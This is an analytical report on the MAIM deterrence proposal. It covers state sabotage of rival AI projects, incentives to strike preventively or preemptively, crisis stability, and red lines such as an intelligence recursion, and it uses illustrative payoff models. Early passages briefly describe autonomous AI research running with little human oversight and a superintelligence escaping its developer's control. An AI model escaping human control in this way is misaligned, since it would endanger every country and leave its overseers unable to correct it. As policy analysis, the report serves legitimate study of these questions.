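# Preemption incentives and crisis instability in mutual AI sabotage deterrence

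## What is deterrence by mutual AI sabotage?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which rival states keep each other from dominating AI by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a full attack. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). The paper is about what governments will do when they think a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

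Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors) and competitiveness (using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces). MAIM has drawn most of the attention, and much of the criticism concerns timing. A government that relies on the threat of sabotage may feel pressure to sabotage a rival early, on poor evidence, because it fears losing the chance.

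### The argument of 2025

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the imbalance of power that would arise if only one state had a superintelligence to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains how this imbalance would come about. A state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons, and counters to other states' weapons, faster than any rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja give advanced missile defences, next-generation drones and destructive cyberweapons as examples, but the pace of invention worries them more than any single weapon. States can tolerate many ordinary gaps in military strength, though these leave them worse off. This gap would probably let the leading state dominate its rivals completely. At the extreme, that state might find a way to neutralise its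 rivals' nuclear forces, the one thing that protects them from attack. Here, "decisive capability" means an AI-derived advantage large enough to dominate or disarm rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises of good behaviour would help much. Russia, they argue, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

The rival might instead lose control of what it builds. According to the same two authors, the most likely route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Progress could then become very fast, and the developer could lose control of the result. A superintelligence outside anyone's control would endanger every country, including the developer's allies.

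So a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds or goes wrong. This gives the argument most of its force, because a government can want the project stopped without deciding which outcome is more likely, or even believing that its rival is malicious.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can clearly stop a rival's AI project for now. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and would lose ground in the race by doing so.

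The last step is deterrence. A government considering a race for superintelligence expects its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished, so it holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

The steps of this argument depend on one another, so a critic can challenge it at several points. If superintelligence gave its owner only a modest advantage, rivals could tolerate it, as they tolerate other military disadvantages. If an AI project could survive an attack, the threat of sabotage would be empty. Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe, and a leader who doubts the threat, or who expects the project to finish before anyone acts, may race anyway.

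Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal combines a descriptive claim with a policy claim, and this ambiguity explains much of the confusion in the debate about it. The descriptive claim is that MAIM already exists in outline, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to do it. Every frontier developer therefore faces the threat, whether or not any government announces it. The policy claim is that governments should acknowledge this threat and manage it, turning what Hendrycks and Khoja call "the default regime of unstructured preemption" into an orderly system of deterrence. When critics object to the policy by showing that threats of sabotage are dangerous, defenders often respond with the descriptive claim that the danger already existed.

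### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

Maiming attacks are attacks meant to disable or delay a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues place them on an escalation ladder, a list of possible responses ordered from mild to severe, which Cold War strategists also used. The ladder includes the spying that prepares for these attacks and the war that might follow them.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got. Nothing breaks at this stage, though every later rung depends on the information.
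2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly degrade the project, so that it slows down or produces a disappointing system. The model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker disrupts datacenters or the infrastructure that they depend on, and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. **Physical strikes on datacenters.** The authors expect some leaders to consider these if the milder measures fail, but think that they would probably be unnecessary.
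5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens or hits things that have nothing to do with AI, and the confrontation joins the ordinary ladder of military escalation that ends in open war.

A victim can overlook or deny an attack on the second rung but not one on the fourth, where its own public will probably demand a response. Hendrycks and Khoja see the lower rungs as a way to warn the rival as well as slow it down. A limited intervention shows the rival that its activities are causing alarm and that the other side is willing to go further. They would reserve the most severe threats for especially risky activities, and their leading candidate for a red line (an act or threshold that a state says, or implies, will bring a response) is the intelligence recursion. If a rival ignored the early interventions and kept fortifying its project, it would reveal its intentions, and other states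 could then justify stronger steps.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to maintain this deterrence. Governments should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a state does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build datacenters in remote places, so that a strike on one would not endanger a city. They should make their projects transparent enough for rivals to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance, and accept inspections, which AI systems could partly carry out. They should also not harden their AI facilities against attack. The precedent for leaving them vulnerable is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences and so agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the original paper also lists ways to verify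 where AI hardware is, and MAIM calls for continuing talks among several states to refine the red lines.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear weapons alone did not create mutual assured destruction. In the early 1950s, American bombers and their bombs sat on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise Soviet attack might have destroyed most of them. American planners considered making the force harder to destroy, or launching the bombers first whenever a Soviet attack seemed imminent. The second option gives both sides a reason to hurry, since each knows that the other may be about to launch.

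The first remedy eventually prevailed, above all through missile submarines, which an enemy cannot reliably find. A country with such submarines has a second strike, meaning it can retaliate after absorbing a full attack. Once both sides have one, shooting first no longer saves either side, because the other's retaliation will destroy it anyway. A side that fears an attack can also wait to see whether the alarm is real. The stability of the nuclear standoff depends largely on this ability to wait. Neither superpower relied on it completely, though, and both kept the option of launching on warning, which means firing missiles before an incoming attack has landed.

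MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, as its defenders acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the nuclear system is built around retaliation, while MAIM "represents AI preemption". A state disables a rival's project because the project looks dangerous, without waiting for the rival to attack. The two argue that MAIM therefore needs neither a second strike nor certainty about who carried out an act of sabotage. They add that MAIM would have to hold only for some years, until states could move to a system they can verify better, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to last for generations.

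Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where much of nuclear strategy was developed, draws the opposite lesson from the same contrast in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war between the two sides because neither could gain from a first strike, and that political leaders understood this even while their militaries explored first-strike weapons. He writes that a doctrine enforced by first strikes "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

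The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because destroying a state's AI project does not disarm it. A nuclear power that loses its main datacenters still has its submarines and can retaliate in ways unrelated to AI, so a dispute over a training run might escalate to the fifth rung.

### Terms borrowed from strategy

Deterring people means persuading them not to do something they could do, by making them expect to end up worse off if they do it. Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial works by ensuring that the act would fail. For example, NATO could station enough troops in the Baltic states to stop a Russian invasion before it reached its objectives. Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to harm whoever commits the act, even if it succeeds. NATO could instead leave the Baltic states thinly defended and threaten to strike valuable targets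 inside Russia.

MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, since the racing state is supposed to expect that its project will malfunction. Within days of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a difficulty with this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up in response to the threat or presses on and suffers a maiming attack. If the two losses are about equal, it might as well press on and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because it forces that state to spend on protection what it would otherwise spend on research, and can steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a more modest benefit than stopping the race, although they also do not expect any state to race no matter what against the response they describe.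 MAIM also threatens punishment at the upper rungs of the ladder, where the attacker targets things other than AI.

The distinction between preemption and prevention matters more for the question of striking early. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, sets out the standard definitions. Preemption is attacking because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack and wants to strike first. In June 1967, for example, Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours. Prevention is attacking now because the attacker expects the other side to become too strong later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to avoid facing a nuclear-armed Iraq.

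International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one. Preemptive wars are also extremely rare. Mueller and his colleagues regard the 1967 Arab-Israeli war as arguably the only unambiguous case in a century, while preventive wars are uncommon but more frequent. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, and a war can have both motives. In 1914 German leaders had a preventive motive, because they feared that Russia's industrial growth would soon make it too powerful to defeat. Once the July crisis had begun, Germany, Russia and France also had a preemptive motive, because each wanted to strike before its enemies could.

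Politicians have blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention for years. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy classed almost every kind of first strike as preemption, and Washington and London described the invasion of Iraq the same way, although it was clearly preventive by the older definitions. Writers on AI also mix the terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define MAIM by "preventive sabotage" and elsewhere call such action preemptive. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, which is prevention in the strict sense, and then use "preventive war" for the open war that a state might start if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Mazarr describes the same doctrine as both a threat of preventive war and a "relentless danger of preemptive action", even though Mueller, his co-author on the critique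 of MAIM, led the 2006 study.

From here on, this report uses "preventive" and "preemptive" in their strict senses, whatever term a given author uses. Most maiming attacks are preventive in this sense, because they target a project that would make the rival too strong later. An attack is preemptive when a government believes the other side is about to attack, for instance by striking its datacenters, and tries to disable the rival's means of attack first. A frightened government could easily have both motives.

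The remaining term is crisis stability, the degree to which neither side gains by striking first once a confrontation has begun. Two air forces parked in the open within range of each other have very little of it, because whichever takes off first can destroy the other on the ground. Nuclear specialists often define the term more narrowly. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* gives a former Pentagon negotiator's definition, "the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first". In remarks that the Carnegie Endowment (2013) summarised, the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton described a relationship as stable when neither state perceives a reason to change its forces, or to use them, out of worry that the other might go first in a crisis. He is right to emphasise perception, because a government acts on what it believes about its rival, and that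 belief may be wrong.

Fear of this kind can also reinforce itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the founders of nuclear strategy, considered two players who each have some small initial reason to attack. The first player knows that the second may strike, so it has a reason to strike first. The second player can work this out and now has more to fear than before, which the first can work out in turn. Schelling called the result a "multiplier" effect. He wanted to know whether it could occur between two rational players who fully understood their situation, or whether somebody had to be making a mistake.

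### The dispute

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM "potentially stable" because they expect stability only if governments keep up the measures they recommend. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect something close to the situation at the airfields of the early 1950s. They argue that nobody will know when a rival's AI development has reached the critical moment, so each side will watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misperception will become likely. The result, they write, "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

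The two camps disagree less about the underlying pressure than these phrases suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states toward early or mistaken attacks, and write that among rational states without cooperative measures "escalation is unavoidable". But they attribute this pressure to the race to superintelligence, not to MAIM, and think that open threats, clear escalation ladders and inspections make it less dangerous. Rehman and colleagues think that a standing threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence would increase the pressure. Mazarr has since proposed nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and harden those projects in case the promise failed.

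## When does waiting look more dangerous than attacking?

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to study how it could stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. His report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), lists options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to military strikes on Chinese datacenters. Wilkins (2026) put the strikes in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. At an event a week later, Stokes said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

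How sure a government has to be before it attacks depends on whether it could still attack later. If it could, it has little to lose by waiting until it knows the project is a threat, and it avoids starting a fight with a nuclear power over a project that threatened nobody. Waiting looks more dangerous when the chance to attack is slipping away. Strategists call this "use it or lose it" pressure, and in the case of AI a government could lose several different things.

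### What disappears while a government waits

Waiting can look more dangerous than attacking when a rival may move its project out of reach. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists ways a developer can do this. It can put active defences around its datacenters, hide them, build them to withstand damage, or spread the work over so many sites, some of them in allied countries, that no single loss matters much. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in order to deter attacks on it. The plan may well succeed once the work is complete. During construction, though, a Chinese planner faces a closing window in which an attack would still work, and can estimate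 when it will end if they know the construction schedule.

The rival's AI may also become good enough to stop the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised this as an objection to MAIM, and Mazarr has since repeated it. A state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked can use it to prevent the attack, which gives the state a "veto power" over its rivals' threats. A government that expects to finish in time therefore has little reason to hold back, which weakens deterrence. The same prospect also makes waiting more dangerous for its rival, whose threat will stop working on a date it does not know. A defensive AI may enter service without any outward sign, unlike a bunker, which satellites can photograph under construction. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising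 its deterrent.

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could neutralise a nuclear power's deterrent. He argues that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it, and that a state can deliver nuclear weapons in many ways besides missiles. This argument is stronger for retaliation than for sabotage. A program that finds and fixes vulnerabilities in a datacenter's software needs no factory, so covert sabotage could stop working years before nuclear retaliation does.

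Finally, the rival may be planning a maiming attack too, so the government may lose its own project. Fear of that attack, rather than of the rival's success, is a preemptive motive, while fear of hardened datacenters or of the veto is a preventive one. The preemptive motive needs a separate model because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

### The price of a closing window

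The preventive case is simpler because only one government has to decide. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, a government is watching a rival's project.

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real, in other words that the project will give the rival decisive capability if nobody stops it.
- *L* is the loss that the government suffers if the rival succeeds.
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.
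- *s*₀ is the chance that an attack works now, and *s*₁ is the chance that it works later, after the government has waited long enough to learn the truth.

A government that attacks now pays *C* whatever the truth turns out to be. It also suffers *L* if the threat was real and the attack failed, so its expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*₀)*L*. A government that waits pays nothing if the project was harmless. If the threat was real, it attacks late, pays *C* at that point, and suffers *L* if the late attack fails. Its expected loss is *p*[*C* + (1 − *s*₁)*L*]. Comparing the two, attacking now is better when

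(1 − *p*)*C* < *p*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)*L*

The left side is the expected cost of attacking a harmless project, and the right side is the expected cost of being late. The formula assumes that a late attack would still be worthwhile, which requires *s*₁*L* to exceed *C*.

Let *L* be 100, *C* be 20 and *s*₀ be 0.7. If waiting lowers the chance of success only slightly, to 0.6, the government should attack now if it puts *p* above 2/3. If waiting lowers the chance to 0.3, the threshold for *p* falls to 1/3. In the second case the government may attack on a suspicion that is more likely wrong than right, even though the rival, the weapons and the stakes are the same. When *s*₁ drops below 0.2, a late attack is no longer worth its cost, so waiting effectively means giving up the attack. The threshold then stays at 2/7, or about 29 percent, even if a veto takes *s*₁ to zero. If an attack will work just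 as well later, the right side of the formula is zero and the government should always find out first.

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes this choice in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A fearful superpower that sees signs its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for clearer information, or it can attack because it thinks retaliation and escalation might be less harmful than lasting domination by the rival. Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design. He describes the consequences of missing a real threat as "existential".

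The loss may be existential, but that alone does not justify attacking now. The formula multiplies *L* by *s*₀ − *s*₁, the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of success. A government that faces catastrophe still does better to wait if its attack will work equally well next year. But when *L* is very large, even a small reduction matters. If waiting lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.6, raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/6. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead.

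The cost of the attack matters as much as the size of the loss. The table gives the value of *p* above which attacking now is better, with *L* still at 100 and *s*₀ at 0.7.

| Cost of attacking (*C*) | Window closes slightly (*s*₁ = 0.6) | Window closes a lot (*s*₁ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (say, deniable hacking) | 33% | 11% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 60 (say, a missile strike) | 86% | 86% |

The table overstates hacking's chances by making it as likely to succeed as a missile strike. Mueller points out, however, that an attack with little downside for the attacker can be tempting even if it has a tiny chance of success, and that some ways of attacking AI targets would have very little downside. The closing window makes no difference to the missile strike in this range, because the consequences for the attacker are so serious that a late strike would at best break even in either column. The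 government would therefore have to be nearly certain before striking at all. If these proportions are roughly right, "use it or lose it" pressure should first lead to early and poorly justified covert sabotage. It would lead to open war mainly through escalation, or through a government that greatly underestimated *C*.

The model favors waiting in one respect, since it assumes that the government eventually learns the truth about what its rival is building. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly from a thousand incremental steps, with no single moment that gives anyone the chance to impose hegemony, and he thinks this will reduce the temptation to attack. It should, but only for governments with intelligence good enough to learn the truth before their chance of a successful attack falls far. Suppose that this chance falls by only one percentage point a month, but that a government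 needs three years to find out what its rival is building. By then it has lost 36 points, and the threshold is about 36 percent, nearly as low as with the sharply closing window in the table. If the government learns nothing by waiting, the threshold is 2/7 however slowly the chance of success falls, because delay then only makes an attack less likely to work.

Two of Mazarr's objections to MAIM are also hard to reconcile. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and he also argues that MAIM would create a hair-trigger balance. But a government loses little by letting its chance to attack pass if the attack would probably fail. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 20, a government whose attack has less than a one-in-five chance of working should not attack at any value of *p*. If Mazarr is right about the targets,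 governments have less reason to strike early than he fears. He could reply that leaders act on their beliefs and may overestimate their saboteurs. That is plausible, but the danger would then come from overconfidence, and better knowledge of what sabotage can do would reduce it.

Much also depends on which government is deciding. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if Chinese military planners believed the United States was on track to build superintelligence, they would have to accept permanent subordination or take military action, perhaps through limited strikes or cyberattacks on datacenters, chip plants and research facilities. Mueller thinks they might do neither. China could let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and count on being better at putting the technology to use. Its leaders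 might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. A government with this outlook would assign *L* a low value, and with the other numbers unchanged, no attack is worthwhile once *L* drops below about 29. Sabotage could even work against its interests by damaging the research its spies were copying.

### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

War destroys some of what states are fighting over, so two governments in this position should both prefer a deal. The stronger one could promise never to use its superintelligence against the weaker one, and the weaker one could call off its attack. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why states fail to reach such bargains. One of his answers is that they may disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem. One side may later want to break a bargain that suits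 both now, and no authority above states can enforce it.

Shifting power makes this problem especially hard to resolve. In an invented example, two states share something worth 100 this decade and another 100 the next. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner of a war fought now takes everything for both decades. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. By next decade its chance of winning will be only 0.2, so a war then would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and the rising state will have no reason to offer it more than that. The declining state therefore fights now, because even if the rising state gives it the whole 100 this decade, peace is worth only 100 + 10 = 110 to it.

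Both states would have gained from a settlement. The rising state can expect only 50 from the war, so a split of 140 to the declining state and 60 to itself would leave each of them 10 better off. But that split requires the rising state to give up 40 next decade, when nobody could make it give up more than 10, so the declining state cannot rely on that promise, even if it is sincere. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, its later share would be worth 40, and a payment of 90 now would be enough to keep the peace. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalises the point, tracing the breakdown of bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power.

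AI could produce shifts of this kind. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory to a conflict between AI systems and humanity, but its reasons for expecting conflict also apply to states that own such systems. AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and the capabilities of systems that improve themselves could grow much faster. Both parties to a bargain can therefore expect its terms to change. AI capabilities are also hard to measure, which adds the other problem Fearon identified, disagreement about who would win.

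The commitment problem also explains why, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. American leaders might mean it, but once they or their successors had decisive capability, Russia could not hold them to it. In the closing-window model, a believable promise that cut *L* from 100 to 30 would raise the threshold for attacking to about 95 percent, whether *s*₁ was 0.6 or 0.3, but a promise that nobody believed would leave *L* at 100. A limit on the growth of power itself could help if the other side could check it, because the rising state would then never reach the position from which it could break its word.

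The leading state also has reason to worry about declining power. A state that has just built the first AGI is at the peak of its relative strength and can only lose ground as others catch up. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The closing-window model suggests one possible reason. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology is possible and what it can do, so it has fewer doubts about *p* and *L* than a state trying to interpret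 another's project. Most writing about MAIM describes the laggard attacking the leader, but this finding is a reason to watch the leader as well.

### Two sides that fear each other

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival is building and not planning an attack of its own. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) introduces the two-sided problem with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar just left. But each may think that the other is about to fire, or that the other expects him to fire, so either may shoot in self-defence even if the other would only have shot for the same reason.

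In a second, numerical example, two governments each decide whether to strike without knowing what the other has decided. The table shows the payoffs for one government, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 0 | −*b* |
| **Government strikes** | −*a* | −*c* |

Let *r* be the chance, in this government's view, that the rival will strike. Waiting then has an expected loss of *rb*, and striking has an expected loss of *rc* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If *b* is larger than *c*, striking is better when

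*r*/(1 − *r*) > *a*/(*b* − *c*)

On the right, *a* is the loss from attacking a rival that would have waited. The difference *b* − *c* is the loss the government avoids by striking when the rival is going to strike anyway. Schelling derives the same rule and describes the ratio as the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. If *a* is 20, *b* is 80 and *c* is 60, a government should strike if it puts *r* above 1/2. If striking first gives better protection, so that *c* is only 40, the threshold falls to 1/3.

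Both governments do best here if both wait, but they can still end up fighting, because a government that is certain of being attacked does better to attack. In 1958 Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could have a "multiplier" effect on the danger, and found that it does not between players who calculate. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. Suppose the payoffs make attacking the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds 1/2. If each side's fixed chance is 20 percent, both wait. If one side's is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks as well. When neither side's fixed chance is high enough to make the other strike, both can see this, so neither has a reason to attack out of fear that the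 other is afraid.

The spiral returns once the players no longer calculate perfectly. The more frightened a householder is, the more likely he is to shoot, and the burglar can see his hand shaking. A government can behave the same way even if every official is rational, because a cabinet that decides by majority may be more likely to vote for war as the danger grows. Schelling also found that the spiral can arise when each side has a single rational decision-maker who relies on an imperfect warning system, which might mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or the reverse. As the danger of attack rises, it makes sense to accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. But each false alarm may trigger an attack on the other side, which therefore has more to fear and acts on weaker evidence itself.

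Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds to that half of the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both then settle at 20 percent. If each adds four-fifths instead, they settle at 50 percent, the threshold at which even a calmly calculating government becomes willing to strike when *c* is 60. If each adds the full amount, both chances keep rising until attack is certain.

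Rivals in AI resemble the nervous players more than the calculating ones. Schelling's reassuring result requires both sides to know how likely the other is to attack, and secrecy about AI projects and sabotage plans makes that unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands will routinely spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, even when little is at stake. They say this to show that MAIM does not depend on an announcement, but it also makes preparations poor evidence of intentions. An agency that finds foreign code in a datacenter's control system cannot easily tell whether it is a routine precaution or the start of an attack. The two sides would also disagree about who the aggressor was. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a bid for dominance.

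### Would AI powers fall into a preemptive spiral?

Arnold thinks that uncertainty could drive two AI powers into a "preemptive spiral". Each government reasons that its rival will attack once the rival believes that the government is close to superintelligence, and that the government will lose if this happens. It concludes that "we must attack them first", and attacking seems more urgent if the rival also appears close. Each side knows that the other can reason the same way, which adds to the pressure.

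The argument starts soundly. A rival whose window is closing may well attack, so *r* can be high without anyone being nervous. A state that has staked its future on one project would also suffer badly from losing it, so *b* is large. But the conclusion also requires that striking first make the rival's attack less harmful, a premise Arnold does not defend. That reduction in harm, *b* − *c*, may be small between AI powers. In 1967 Israel bombed the aircraft that it feared would bomb Israel, but a state that destroys its rival's datacenters leaves the rival's missiles and hacking units intact and gives the rival a reason to use them.

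A government that has lost its datacenters can usually retaliate and bring the rival down to the same level, for the same reason that the rival can. This weakens the case for striking first to avoid falling behind, which assumes that only one side's project is destroyed and the other side wins the race. Schelling illustrates this with gunfighters in the Old West, where the advantage lay in drawing first. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. With *a* at 20 and *b* at 80, raising *c* to 75 means that a government should not strike unless it puts the chance of being attacked above 4/5. Arnold's final clause, about the rival being close, describes a preventive motive, which can justify an attack even if the rival has no plans to attack.

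Sabotaging a datacenter gives little protection, so a government that wanted real protection would have to attack its rival's missiles and hacking units. Mueller includes attacks on a rival's offensive capabilities among the ways to protect an AI project, and warns that they could set off a major war. Such an attack might bring *c* down to 40. It would also raise *a*, because needlessly attacking a nuclear power's armed forces is a far worse mistake than needlessly sabotaging a datacenter. With *a* at 60, the threshold is 3/5, compared with 1/3 when *a* was 20.

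For these reasons the pressure on AI powers to strike early is probably more preventive than preemptive, and Mueller likewise regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. The ability to hit back does a lot to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack on its datacenters, but much less to reassure one that fears a rival will soon be too strong to resist.

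Striking first becomes more attractive if the datacenters themselves run the weapons. Mueller writes that the capabilities enthusiasts expect from AGI include offensive cyber power that others cannot withstand and defences that make a state invulnerable to nuclear attack. If a state's cyberattacks came from thousands of AI agents in a handful of datacenters, destroying those datacenters would disarm it, like bombing the crowded airfields of the early 1950s. If that brought *c* down to 20, with *a* at 20 and *b* at 80, the threshold would be 1/4. A state that relies on AI to stop incoming missiles also has more reason to strike first. Its *b* is higher because it would lose a great deal if the first blow took out the AI.

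Covert sabotage has a related weakness, even without AI weapons. It often depends on secret access to the rival's networks, and a rival that is about to attack, or has just attacked, will probably search those networks and shut intruders out. The victim can still fire missiles in response, but less accurately. If missiles are too dangerous to use, a government that depends on such access may therefore feel some of the preemptive pressure that Arnold describes.

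A crisis might also start over another issue, such as Taiwan. Mueller notes that in a war over the island, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Each government would then have good reason to assign *r* a high value, even if the other were far from superintelligence.

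## Could a state tell that its rival had crossed the line?

A government deciding whether to attack early must estimate *p*, the chance that its rival's project is a real threat. In the closing-window model, *p* was given, but a real government would have to estimate it from intelligence. MAIM's defenders hope to make this easier by naming an activity that no harmless project involves. Their leading candidate is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a developer that has an AI that can do world-class research at 100 times the human pace, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

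### Three tests for a red line

David Abecassis applies deterrence theory to the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.) He argues that a red line has to pass three tests:

1. No state can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
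3. It can communicate the line clearly.

MAIM is meant to deter states from building an AI powerful enough to upset the balance of power. Abecassis introduces his framework with the example of an invasion of Taiwan, which would be fairly easy to identify. China could not seize the island by force without a large attack, which other states would detect and recognize as an invasion.

An intelligence recursion does best on the third test, because a ban on letting AI systems run AI research by themselves is easy to state. It is harder to say when the ban applies. If a person approved every experiment the AI systems proposed but understood few of them, the developer could argue that its research was not fully autonomous.

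This matters for the first test too, because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes the AI-assisted research that companies already do. Suppose that AI systems complete nine-tenths of the work on a new model almost instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Ten years of work then takes one year, the same tenfold gain that the paper attributes to a recursion. A real project would gain less because experiments also take computing time, but a state could still get much of the benefit of a recursion without crossing the line. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap in a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, whose argument left out the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

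Abecassis expects developers to approach the line gradually. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more, so a developer can advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that no single one justifies a response. He also thinks the line comes too late. An AI that is allowed to write software unsupervised one month might be used to design a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal the next, which would leave a rival very little time between the permitted activity and the disaster.

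Monitoring is harder still, because a datacenter running thousands of automated AI researchers probably looks much like one answering customers' questions from the outside. Hendrycks has written, in a post that Abecassis quotes, that a recursion would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". But to discern it, a rival would have to find out what the chips were computing as well as how many there were.

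Governments could draw the line earlier, at the development of AI that would make a recursion possible. Abecassis sees several problems with this. A model trained to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so the line would catch ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do. Capabilities also keep growing after the main training run, through further training and software that lets a model use tools and work in stages. If a company must experiment with a model to learn what it can do, a foreign government will usually find out later.

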